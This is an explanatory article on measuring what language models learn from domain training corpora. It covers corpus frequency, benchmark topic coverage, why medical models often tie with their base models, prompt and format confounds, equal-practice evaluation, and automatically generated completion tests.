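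The number of publications on a topic is a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data, but it also affects how hard the task is. On a broad topic, a model can pick the ten references it remembers best from a huge literature, while on a narrow one there may be only a few dozen correct answers. The study therefore probably overstates how much frequency helps a model remember any particular fact.

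Counting names can be misleading too. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rose with how often the corpus used the particular name in the question and with how often it mentioned the entity under any name. The total across all names mattered more, so a search for a single spelling will miss useful mentions. Even a complete count can mislead, because a document full of famous names may still describe an obscure event. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and tested how much worse a model then answered questions about them. The average frequency of the original names did not clearly predict the drop (the correlation was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero).

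When a model's training data is undisclosed, researchers have to count documents in a public corpus instead. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for facts on which web pages disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. Across 32 models, responses included both answers more often when the less common answer had more supporting documents. An increase of one standard deviation in this support was associated with a 15-point increase in the share of responses that included both. The public corpus therefore appears to be a useful guide to the hidden ones, though the paper rightly describes this relationship as an association.

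Public web collections may work as substitutes because they resemble one another. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same trivia questions in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Their similarity also helps explain why continued pretraining on general text can raise an exam score so little. If a new corpus covers a fact well, the base model was probably already trained on text about it, so *p* is high where *k* is high.

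Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That now looks far too pessimistic. Pan and colleagues took their 1,094 questions from web pages that developers' quality filters would normally remove, and the best models failed outright on only 2 to 3 percent. But these facts may be less rare than they seem, because the researchers kept only questions whose answers they could confirm in authoritative sources such as Wikipedia.

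### Hospital shorthand

Web corpora may resemble each other but differ greatly from the text professionals work with. In an exam question, a 27-year-old man "presents to urgent care complaining of chest pain", while a doctor's note might say "27 yo M p/w CP". In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) built a test called MedLingo, which asks the meaning of 100 abbreviations from hospital discharge notes. They then estimated how many documents in public training corpora use each abbreviation in its clinical sense.

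A simple text search can overcount medical terms, because "CA" can mean cancer or California. Jia and colleagues therefore had a language model read up to 500 of the matching documents for each term, then multiplied the total count by the share that used the intended meaning. On an older test of clinical abbreviations, the adjusted counts correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model) than the raw counts did (0.44 to 0.66).

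The table compares some of the terms in the hospital notes and in Dolma, an open corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens.

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Uses in hospital notes | Documents in Dolma (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AVSS** | afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
| **HKS** | heel-knee-shin test | 6,457 | 1 |
| **ppx** | prophylaxis | 20,231 | 594 |
| **GBM** | glioblastoma | 1,824 | 204,479 |

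Across the 100 terms, the rank correlation between the two frequencies was 0.15, which is not significantly different from zero. "AVSS" appeared with its meaning in 12 Dolma documents and in no documents from the other two corpora. Of the models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data is not public, answered the question about it correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered 96 percent of the MedLingo questions correctly, so the test was not unreasonably hard. OLMo 7B, which was trained on Dolma, answered 54 percent correctly.

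The study's notes all came from one hospital, and the researchers chose the terms to cover a range of frequencies, so the correlation might be different for clinical shorthand as a whole. But the mismatch for common terms such as "AVSS" is too large for the sampling to explain.

An exam written in full sentences would hide this weakness from someone choosing a model to read hospital notes. The exam and the web corpus both use textbook language, so they can match each other well even if neither resembles the notes. Training on text like the notes can help a great deal. MeLLaMA 13B, whose medical training included notes from the same hospital database, scored 84 percent on MedLingo, compared with 61 percent for its base model.

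### Uneven topics in finance tests

A benchmark can also leave out large parts of its own field. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, examined three public finance benchmarks. They took the chapters of a corporate finance textbook and a personal finance textbook as lists of topics, and had a language model assign each question to a topic. To measure how evenly the questions were spread, they used normalized entropy:

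$$\frac{H}{\log N} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i}{\log N}$$

Here *N* is the number of topics and *q*ᵢ is the share of questions on topic *i*. The normalized entropy is 1 if every topic has the same number of questions and 0 if all the questions are on one topic. Raising *N* to the power of the normalized entropy gives an effective number of topics, which is easier to interpret. It is the number of equally common topics that would have the same entropy before normalization.

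| Benchmark | Corporate finance: entropy | Effective topics (of 20) | Personal finance: entropy | Effective topics (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **xFinBench** | 0.84 | 12.6 | 0.69 | 5.2 |
| **FinanceMath** | 0.60 | 6.1 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| **BizBench** | 0.61 | 6.3 | 0.74 | 5.9 |
| **Test by Islam and colleagues** | 1.00 | 19.8 | 0.96 | 10.0 |

In corporate finance, the questions in FinanceMath and BizBench are about as varied as those in a test split evenly among 6 of the 20 topics. The public benchmarks concentrate on a few areas, such as financial statements and the time value of money in corporate finance, and debt and taxes, investing, and insurance in personal finance.

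The comparison with the researchers' own test is somewhat unfair, because they generated roughly equal numbers of questions from each chapter of the two books, while the other benchmarks weren't written to follow those books. Even coverage isn't always appropriate, either. A test for mortgage advisers should have more questions about debt than about retirement, and a textbook's chapters don't show how often a professional needs each topic.

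The mix of topics in a test affects how models rank because models have different strengths. On the researchers' personal finance test, GPT-5.4 answered all the retirement planning questions correctly, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini got 80 percent. But GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 on life insurance (83 percent to 50) and on debt and mortgages (84 percent to 53). Each topic has only about 18 questions, so these figures are rough. Still, a test made up mostly of debt and insurance questions could easily reverse the two models' overall ranking.

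Topic imbalance also affects the gain from training. Benchmark coverage is an average over topics,

$$k = \sum_{t} w_t c_t$$

where *w*ₜ is the share of test items on topic *t* and *c*ₜ is the share of those items that the corpus covers. Suppose an insurer trains a model on text that covers 80 percent of the life insurance questions and nothing else. If 2 percent of the test is about life insurance, *k* is 0.016. With *p*, *m* and *g* as in the first example and nothing forgotten, the expected gain is 0.24 points. On a test that gives equal space to all 11 topics, it is about 1.1 points. Neither would show up reliably on 500 items, so the insurer should report the score on life insurance questions separately.

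### When a low score hides knowledge

A model can also score low because it fails to produce knowledge it has. The smallest nanochat models, with 561 million parameters, answered almost none of the supported questions in *NanoKnow*. Gu and colleagues suggest that models of this size can't memorize the facts. But these models also scored below 3 percent when given a web passage containing the answer. They could hardly answer questions at all, so their closed-book scores are weak evidence of which facts they had stored.

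Larger models can also fail to produce facts they have learned. Pan and colleagues gave their questions to GPT-5.6 Sol with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of questions on which the model gave all the documented answers by 14 points, to 45 percent. It had no documents or search tools in either case, so the extra answers must have come from its parameters. Some of the gain may reflect a greater tendency to give a second answer, since the questions had more than one correct answer.

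These cases break the formula's assumption that a model always answers correctly when it knows the fact. If the model produces only a share *r* of the answers it knows and guesses on all other questions, its expected score is *ar* + (1 − *ar*)*g*. Suppose it knows 60 percent of the answers and practice with the question format raises *r* from 0.8 to 0.9. Its score rises by 4.5 points without the model learning any new facts, which is more than the 3.75 points it gained from learning half of the new facts in the first example.

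Researchers can test other explanations for a low score before concluding that a model lacks knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on a sensitive area of biology from a training corpus and had to show that the resulting models lacked this knowledge and weren't just bad at the test. Always choosing the longest option scored 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped the 405 of 1,273 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining questions, a model trained on the full corpus scored 43.2 percent and the most heavily filtered one 34.7 percent. When they instead scored the probability of each answer separately, without showing the model the list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also trained a filtered model and the unfiltered one on almost 99,000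 multiple-choice practice questions unrelated to the filtered subject. Both improved by only about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format didn't explain the gap. Filtered models also did well on a separate open-book test, which showed that they could understand such questions. Together, these checks make missing knowledge by far the most likely explanation for the low scores.

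## Why have domain-trained models often failed to beat their base models on exams?

Developers often adapt a general model to medicine by continuing its pretraining on medical text, and report that the adapted model does better on medical exams. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared each of seven such models with its base model and found that the medical versions were rarely better.

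### Seven medical models and their base models

The two models in each pair differed only in that one had extra medical training. Where developers disclosed the medical text, it came mostly from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The tests were 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, including medical licensing exams and the medical subjects of MMLU.

Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score, and the best prompt for one model is often not the best for another, so Jeong and colleagues chose each model's prompt separately. In the 3-shot setting, where the prompt includes three solved examples, they tried up to 11 layouts with 10 sets of examples and kept the combination that scored best on separate validation questions.

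To allow for chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and subtracted the base model's score from the medical model's each time. The medical model won if the middle 95 percent of these differences lay entirely above zero, and lost if it lay entirely below. Any other result counted as a tie.

With three solved examples in the prompt (the 3-shot setting), the medical models won 12.1 percent of the comparisons, tied 49.8 percent and lost 38.2 percent. Two models accounted for nearly all the wins: BioMistral-7B won on 6 of the 13 tests and OpenBioLLM-70B on 4, and neither lost on any. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost on 12. OpenBioLLM-70B's advantage depended on the solved examples, since without them it won on one test and lost on three.

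A model may learn something from medical training and still tie with its base model, because a test of a few hundred questions can easily miss a gain of 3 or 4 points, as the gain formula showed. The losses are harder to explain, because extra medical text should not make a model worse at medicine.

### What later comparisons found

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), an extended study, covered ten medical models and added questions about hospital notes. The medical models won 26.7 percent of the 3-shot comparisons on these questions, tied 16.7 percent and lost 56.7 percent. Most of the questions supply the note, so they test how well a model reads hospital language more than which facts it has stored. Journal articles may be poor preparation for that, because hospital notes differ in form, content and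 use of jargon.

The 2025 study also trained both models in each pair on practice questions for each test. After that, the medical models did significantly better than their base models on medical-knowledge questions, but by only 1.6 percent on average. They showed no significant advantage on hospital notes.

*Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (Shin and Kim, October 2026) reported a similar failure with a different kind of training. Shin and Kim recorded 40 Korean conference sessions on medicine and finance, and used language models to turn the transcripts into roughly 2,700 question-answer pairs. They made four versions of this corpus, with or without correcting the transcripts first and with or without filtering the finished pairs. Six human experts rated the corrected and filtered version higher than the version with neither step, at 3.58 against 3.36 out of 5. But models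 that could search the corpus answered questions about the sessions no better with the corrected and filtered version.

Shin and Kim then fine-tuned two models directly on the question-answer pairs in each corpus. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks fell by 1.6 points, and the fine-tuned model beat the original in only 9 of 96 combinations of model and test. The experiment was a secondary check, and it doesn't show what continued pretraining on the same material would have done.

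### Rival explanations

Several explanations fit an exam score that fails to rise after domain training. The table gives the evidence that would support each one.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Measurement that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| **The base model already knew the material** | The base model does well on questions written from the corpus | Test the base model on those questions, closed-book |
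| **The exam asks for facts outside the corpus** | The trained model improves on questions from the corpus, but few exam items ask about those facts | Find which exam items the corpus covers and score them separately |
| **Training caused forgetting** | The trained model misses items it used to get right, whatever the format | Compare the models item by item after giving both the same practice |
| **Training disturbed the answer format** | Scores fall even on facts the model still knows, and recover with a suitable prompt or practice | Test the same facts in several formats |
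| **Earlier reports favored one model's prompt** | The published gain shrinks when the base model gets its own prompt | Repeat the comparison with a prompt chosen for each model |
| **Training taught the model very little** | The trained model still misses the corpus facts that its base model didn't know | Test both models on those facts, closed-book |

These explanations can all be true at once. A model may already know most of a corpus, forget a few other facts and become worse at giving its answer as a letter. The explanation about prompts accounts for gains in earlier reports, while the others account for a lack of gains in a fair comparison.

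Suppose the veterinary company's base model scores 40 percent on questions written from the handbook and the trained model scores 75 percent, while both score 60 percent on the exam. The training taught the model a good deal of the handbook that it didn't already know. The company should then split the exam into items the handbook covers and items it doesn't. If the score rises on the covered items and stays the same on the others, coverage mismatch is the likely reason for the flat total. If the score falls on the others, the company has to find out whether the model forgot those facts or only gives its answers in a worse form.

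### How a prompt can create a gain

Strong evidence shows that unfair comparisons can create apparent gains. Jeong and colleagues repeated their comparison without solved examples, but chose the prompt to suit only the medical models and counted any higher score as a win. The medical models' win rate rose from 9.4 to 70.5 percent.

Much of that rise comes from ignoring chance. Without ties, two equally good models each win about half the time, so a win rate near 50 percent wouldn't show a difference between them. The excess over 50 percent is better evidence that the choice of prompt favored the medical models, especially since many of them did no better than their base models in the fair comparison.

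Jeong and colleagues (2025) checked how the developers of nine families of medical models, including two that also process images, had evaluated their models. Six had compared the medical model with its base model. Only two had even partly accounted for the choice of prompt, and none had tested for statistical significance. The original reports are therefore weak evidence that medical training helped, though any particular published gain may still be real.

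### Losing points on the form of the answer

A model can lose the point on a question even when it has learned the right answer. For their main results, Jeong and colleagues required the model to write out an answer that matched the reference, apart from trivial differences such as capitals and punctuation, and counted ambiguous answers as wrong. They also ran a version in which the model could choose only among the answer letters.

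| 3-shot exam questions | Medical model won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model writes its answer freely** | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| **Model can choose only an answer letter** | 11.2% | 74.1% | 14.7% |

Restricting the models to answer letters removed more than half of the losses but added no wins. Much of the apparent damage from medical training was therefore in how the models wrote their answers rather than which option they selected. With the format problem reduced, the medical models typically tie with their base models, and their lack of improvement remains unexplained.

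Shin and Kim found a format effect of similar importance. Their fine-tuning had adapted the models to a chat format. When they tested every model by giving it plain text to continue, fine-tuning appeared to lower scores by 3.1 points. When they used the best format for each model, the drop was 1.6 points. The format mismatch therefore accounts for about half of the drop measured in the first test.

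### Training on the test task

Familiarity with a test's format can also raise a model's score. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's task during training. A developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. The model gets better at that kind of test even if no test items leak. Shallow generalization from semantic duplicates can look similar, but practice on a test's format doesn't require examples that match particular items.

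Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 models without instruction training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such practices. To compare models that had used the same amount of computing power, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

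Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used to pretrain it, *r* is the accuracy from random guessing and ε is noise. Accuracy stays near *r* until computing power reaches the threshold *c*ₑ, then rises at a rate set by α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

The researchers then gave every model the same practice and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests as practice for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. In a separate experiment, they gave practice only to copies of the older models and compared the copies with the originals.

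| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| **Newer models' lead when tested directly** | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| **Newer models' lead after equal practice** | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| **Older models' gain from practice alone** | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |

Giving all the models the same practice removed the newer models' lead, and practice alone raised the older models' scores by about the size of that lead. For GSM8K, this doesn't prove that the newer models were only more familiar with the task, because 600,000 practice problems can also teach mathematics. The MMLU result is more convincing because its practice questions mostly test reading comprehension, so they can't have taught the older models many of the facts MMLU tests.

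Another experiment makes it unlikely that leaked items explain the lead on MMLU. Two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, are normally scored by the probability a model assigns to each answer's text, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead on either. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large lead. Only the format had changed, so the newer models were evidently better at using lettered options.

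A medical model can beat its base model on exams without having learned more medicine if its training included exam-style questions. Training only on journal articles gives a model no such practice and may even make it worse at exams. In their 2025 study, Jeong and colleagues left the three Med42 models out of their exam comparisons because the models' medical training had included questions from the same datasets.

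### What equal practice changes

Giving models the same practice also makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first directly and then after training each model on the benchmark's own practice questions. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

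The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 88 percent of model pairs in the same order, up from 76 percent. Between the two medical benchmarks, MedMCQA and HeadQA, τ rose from 0.62 to 0.80.

Many specialist tests have no practice questions. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, propose a method that needs only one solved example. The model first practices on that example and receives a reward for correct answers. It then answers each test question many times and receives a reward whenever an answer matches its most common answer to that question, so this second stage doesn't use the answer key.

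On mathematics tests, models fine-tuned for reasoning lost most of their advantage once their base models had the same practice. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions and stayed ahead. A real improvement can therefore still show up after equal practice.

Wang and Heckel also used the method on a test of diagnosis from hospital records. Gemma-3-1B's score rose from 21.9 to 42.3 percent, and the medical model MedGemma's rose from 69.4 to 86 percent. The test cases were the only new medical text either model received, so their original scores must have greatly understated their ability because they were unfamiliar with the task.

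Some of the gain may still be specific to this test, since the models practiced on its questions and could have learned which diagnoses are common in it. On a mathematics test, Wang and Heckel found that models did almost as well on questions they hadn't practiced on, but they don't report a similar check for the hospital test. The method can also fail badly. Without the solved example, one small model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93 percent of its responses, because always giving the same answer guarantees agreement.

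A hospital that plans to use a model without extra training needs to know how it performs that way, and Zhang and colleagues recommend direct testing for this. Giving models equal practice before the test is more useful for finding out whether a lower score reflects missing knowledge or an unfamiliar task.

### Hardt's position

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote both papers on equal practice from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has since written a book on benchmarks. He considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to the introduction to an October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*. He also calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

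Hardt explained the reasoning behind that phrase in an earlier essay, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test data locked away, but they put it online and competed on it for years. Benchmarks still drove progress because they ranked models reliably. Image-recognition models that did better on one dataset usually did better on others too, although their scores changed.

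Hardt argues that language models have weakened this defense because each one trains on different and often unknown data. A worse model that scores higher "may have simply crammed better for the test". The remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

Practice is a good remedy for unequal preparation, but it can't correct a coverage mismatch, because it doesn't change which facts the exam covers. Hardt also defends benchmarks mainly as a way to rank models, while a developer who wants to know what a model learned from a corpus needs the size of the gain.

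### Forgetting and worse prediction

Further training can also make a model worse at predicting text from the field it is training on. Öncel and colleagues trained five older models, from the smallest GPT-2 to LLaMA-7B, on separate fields from Wikipedia and scientific papers. They made one pass through each field's text, then measured perplexity on other text from the same field. Among the 20 fields they report, perplexity improved on the scientific papers but got worse on the Wikipedia text, which was more like the models' original training data.

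In some Wikipedia fields, the GPT-2 models got worse at predicting the text they had seen at the start of this extra training. This fits the idea that a model gains little from text like what it has already learned. But prior knowledge alone would explain only a lack of improvement, so the training must also have disrupted something in the models.

When Öncel and colleagues looked at OLMo-1B's predictions token by token, they found that most of the damage from further training was on a few tokens that carry no information about the field, especially line breaks. After training on high-energy physics, the model got better at predicting words such as "asymptotic" and worse at words such as "specifically". A developer who saw only the average across tokens might conclude that the model had forgotten part of the field, when it had mainly become worse at predicting line breaks.

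The study is a useful warning about perplexity, but it does little to explain why medical models fail to beat their base models on exams. It didn't test the models on exams, the models are small and old by current standards, and larger models were less affected.

Shin and Kim looked for forgetting more directly and concluded that it did not explain their 1.6-point drop. They expected forgetting to harm general knowledge most, but scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by only 0.98 points, while scores on the medical and financial tests fell by 1.93. They would also expect overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) to do more damage with larger training sets, but they found no sign of this. Repeated training runs typically differed by only 0.46 points, so unstable training is also an unlikely cause.

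The argument against forgetting is not conclusive, because training on some medical facts might interfere most with other medical facts, making the medical test score fall further than MMLU. A drop in the average can also hide larger gains and losses on individual items. Counting the items that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right would show this, if the changes persist across prompts and after practice.

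### Prior knowledge or missing coverage?

Jeong and colleagues suggest that the medical models gained little because their base models already had strong medical knowledge. This is plausible because almost all the medical models trained mainly on PubMed text, which is also common in open collections used for general pretraining. But a model doesn't necessarily remember an article it has seen, and the developers of most of these base models haven't published their training data.

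The exam results don't settle whether domain-trained models failed to improve mainly because their base models already knew the material. If that were the main reason, weaker base models should have gained more. BioMistral-7B fits this explanation, since it improved on a rather weak base model. BioMedGPT-LM-7B also started from a small, older model but scored below it on nearly every test. Differences in format and training could explain the contrast, so it isn't strong evidence against that explanation.

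Coverage mismatch would produce the same small gains. Jeong and colleagues did not measure how many exam answers the medical corpora contained or test the base models on questions written from those corpora. Without such evidence, coverage mismatch remains only a possible cause of these results.

The evidence is better for the conference corpus, because Shin and Kim tested what models knew without it. Six small models scored 0.231 out of 1 on questions about the sessions without documents, and 0.748 when they could search the fully processed corpus. More than a third of the question-answer pairs contained knowledge that neither of two leading models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could produce on its own. The corpus therefore contained a good deal that the models in the fine-tuning experiment probably didn't know.

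But Shin and Kim did not report how many of the benchmark items the corpus covered, or how the fine-tuned models did on the session questions without documents. That closed-book test would take little work. If the fine-tuned models improved on the session questions, they had learned facts that the benchmarks did not test. Otherwise, they had not learned the facts in training, and a better-matched exam would not have shown a gain.

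## How can raw text be turned into a completion test?

Testing what a model learned from a corpus requires test items taken from that corpus, and writing hundreds by hand is slow. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız automated this in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*. Their program takes sentences from a corpus, cuts each one off just before a specialist term, and checks how highly a model ranks that term as the next word, so nobody has to write questions or wrong options.

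One of their prompts reads "Federated Learning is an advanced machine learning technique proposed by", and the target is "Google". (Federated learning trains a shared model on many devices without collecting their data in one place.)

A language model continues sentences throughout pretraining, so even a small model without instruction training can take a completion test. Multiple-choice questions are harder for such a model. In one example, Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL, an older model, to choose the capital of France from four lettered options, and it picked Paris. When they added three solved questions about other capitals before the question and reordered the options, it picked Madrid.

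### From papers to prompts

Sharma and colleagues built tests for artificial intelligence, population biology, economics, and the physics of social systems. They started from 1.56 million papers on arXiv, a public research repository.

The program first looks for keywords in the abstracts of a field's papers. It collects phrases of two to seven words that contain no digits, occur at least five times, and consist of words that appear together unusually often. When two phrases have very similar embeddings (a cosine similarity above 0.85), it keeps the shorter one, such as "complex network" instead of "complex networks". The target is about 300 keywords per field, half of them two words long. The economics list includes "monetary policy" and "income inequality".

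Next, the program splits the full papers into sentences and matches them to the keywords. A sentence matches a keyword if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. The sentence doesn't have to contain the keyword, so one about an agent that learns to maximize its reward can match "reinforcement learning". The program also removes citations and formatting codes, and discards sentences that still contain unusual characters.

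It then needs a list of target words for each keyword, and Sharma and colleagues tried two ways of choosing them. Term frequency (TF) favors the words that occur most often in the keyword's sentences. Its weakness is that some frequent words are common throughout the field and say little about the keyword. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects for this. If we treat all the sentences matched to one keyword as a single document, the usual formula is

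$$\text{TF-IDF}(w,k) = \text{TF}(w,k) \times \log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

where TF(*w*, *k*) is the number of times word *w* occurs in the sentences for keyword *k*, *N* is the number of keywords, and *n*<sub>w</sub> is the number of keywords whose sentences contain *w*. Suppose there are 300 keywords and the word "training" occurs with all of them. The logarithm of 300/300 is 0, so "training" scores 0 however frequent it is. If "Bellman" (from the Bellman equation) occurs 20 times with "reinforcement learning" and with only two other keywords, it scores 20 × log 100, or about 92.

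In the paper's lists, TF mostly selects general technical vocabulary, while TF-IDF selects more names of particular methods, programs and people.

| Keyword | Some targets chosen by TF | Some targets chosen by TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| **machine learning** | regression, supervised, forest | XGBoost, AdaBoost, perceptron |
| **reinforcement learning** | policy, rewards, transition | Bellman, bandit, shaping |
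| **deep learning** | convolutional, speech, hardware | AlexNet, PyTorch, Hinton |

Finally, the program finds a target word in a matching sentence and uses the part of the sentence before it as the prompt. For example, the veterinary handbook's sentence on milk fever could become the prompt "Milk fever in dairy cows follows a fall in blood", with "calcium" as the target.

Every answer in a test made this way from the handbook is in the corpus, but corpus coverage may still be low. If the handbook mentions copper poisoning in sheep only twice, the topic won't yield a keyword, and a fact about it will enter the test only if its sentence matches another keyword. The paper's sample targets are also all words, not numbers, so a test like this would probably omit drug doses and normal body temperatures, which a veterinarian has to get right.

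### Scoring by prediction rank

At the cut, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The prediction rank is the position of the correct token when the tokens are sorted from most to least probable, so the best rank is 1.

Suppose a model's ranks on ten prompts are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 20, 400 and 9,000. The mean is 944.3, which describes none of the prompts well, because a single bad prediction accounts for almost all of it. Sharma and colleagues therefore use a trimmed mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest 20 percent of the ranks:

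$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} r_{(i)}$$

Here *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest of the *n* ranks, and *k* is 20 percent of *n*. With ten prompts, *k* is 2, so the formula drops the ranks 1, 1, 400 and 9,000 and averages the other six, which gives 6.8.

Trimming makes the score steadier but hides some learning. If training improves the worst rank from 9,000 to 50, that prompt is still among the two worst, so the trimmed mean stays at 6.8. If training improves it to 1, the trimmed mean falls to 3.7. Researchers who want to know which facts a model learned should compare each prompt's rank before and after training. Sharma and colleagues also calculated ordinary means and found the same overall patterns.

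Ranks are easier to compare between models than probabilities, because some models are generally more confident than others. A model calculates a score for each token, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum to get a probability. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If another model's scores are all twice as large, its probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The second token's probability has halved, but its rank is still 2. Training a model to follow instructions can change its confidence in this way, so a drop in probability doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost knowledge.

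Ranks lose information, though, because a token in second place might have a probability of 0.49 or 0.001. Sharma and colleagues note that probabilities can reveal small changes that averaged ranks obscure, and they report both.

Models also differ in how they split words into tokens. GPT-2 XL has a single token for "reinforcement", while Llama 2 splits it into pieces including "rein" and "cement". Predicting a whole word and predicting its first piece are slightly different tasks, so small differences between the ranks of unrelated models don't mean much. A model and its continued-pretraining version normally share a vocabulary, which makes their ranks directly comparable.

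The researcher also needs the model's full ranking of tokens. Anyone can get this from a model with downloadable weights, but commercial services usually reveal only the few most likely tokens, if any. The method is therefore of little use for most closed models.

### Agreement with an expert test

To check the method, Sharma and colleagues made a test by hand in their own field. They took 281 prompts and targets from the 2025 edition of *Understanding Deep Learning*, a textbook by Simon Prince. One prompt describes how neighboring gradients stop being correlated in deeper networks, and the target is the name of this problem, "shattered gradients". They also gave Claude Sonnet 4 the program's top 20 keywords for artificial intelligence and had it write 50 prompts for each keyword.

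They then scored six models without instruction training on all three tests. Scores on the expert test had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the automatic TF test and 0.91 with scores on the Claude-written test. They had no expert tests for the other three fields, so they used Claude-written tests as the reference there.

With only six models, the correlations are uncertain. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.91, and from about 0.91 to almost 1 for the correlation of 0.99. The agreement between the automatic and expert tests is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the Claude-written test could be a considerably worse substitute for the expert test than 0.91 suggests.

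A high correlation across different models is also fairly easy to get. The models came from different developers and generations, and a newer, larger model will usually beat an older, smaller one on any sensible test of AI vocabulary. Even perplexity had a high correlation on economics. The validation therefore shows that the automatic test can tell strong models from weak ones, but not that it can detect what a model learned from one round of training, which is what a developer needs.

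The reference tests aren't fully independent either. The Claude-written test uses the program's own keywords, so agreement between the two can't show that those keywords represent the field. If the program missed an important part of economics, the Claude-written test would miss it too. The expert test avoids this problem because its prompts come from a textbook, but it covers only artificial intelligence. All three tests also measure only how well a model predicts a missing term at the end of a passage, so none of them shows whether a model that ranks the right term highly also answers ordinary questions well.

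### Detecting what training changed

The domain-training experiments are more relevant for a developer because they compare versions of the same model. Sharma and colleagues trained each version of Llama2-7B either on text about one field (artificial intelligence, computational linguistics, materials science, or culture and the humanities) or on one of two mixtures that included AI text. They then tested every version on artificial intelligence.

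The versions trained on AI or on computational linguistics, a neighboring field, ranked the AI terms better than the versions trained on unrelated fields did. Across the versions, scores on the Claude-written test had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on the TF test, 0.89 with scores on the TF-IDF test, and a weaker correlation with perplexity.

GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern, with larger changes. Its ranks improved substantially after just 500 training steps on AI text. Sharma and colleagues also trained some versions on two fields, one after the other. The second field affected the results more, but the first still had an effect. A version trained on AI and then on materials science did much better on the AI test than one trained only on materials science.

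This is good evidence that the test responds to relevant training, but weaker evidence that the models learned facts, because text about AI also teaches them which words researchers in the field tend to use.

Sharma and colleagues looked into this by checking which words GPT-2 XL predicted better after training on AI text. The quarter of words whose predictions improved most were closer in meaning to the phrase "Computer Science Artificial Intelligence" than the quarter whose predictions improved least. The effect is small (Cohen's *d* of 0.31), meaning that a random word from the first group would be closer to the phrase than a random word from the second about 59 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless take it as strong evidence of real expertise. The 100 words with the most improvement include "made", "best" and "future", while the 100 with the least include "autoencoders",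 "hyperparameters" and "backpropagate", which are all central to the field.

The test can also track a model through its original pretraining. The developers of the open model OLMo-2 have published copies saved at many points in training, and Sharma and colleagues tested about 100 of them. On the physics of social systems, the prediction ranks improved quickly over the first 5 percent of training and more slowly after that. In the developers' own logs, scores on 16 multiple-choice tasks leveled off about halfway through training, while the model's perplexity kept improving. The prediction ranks leveled off much more gradually than the multiple-choice scores, so they can show progress after those scores stop improving.

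The ranks improved more clearly again when training switched to a smaller set of high-quality text at the end. The better text may not be the only cause, because developers usually also reduce the size of each parameter update in this last phase, which tends to improve a model's predictions regardless of the text.

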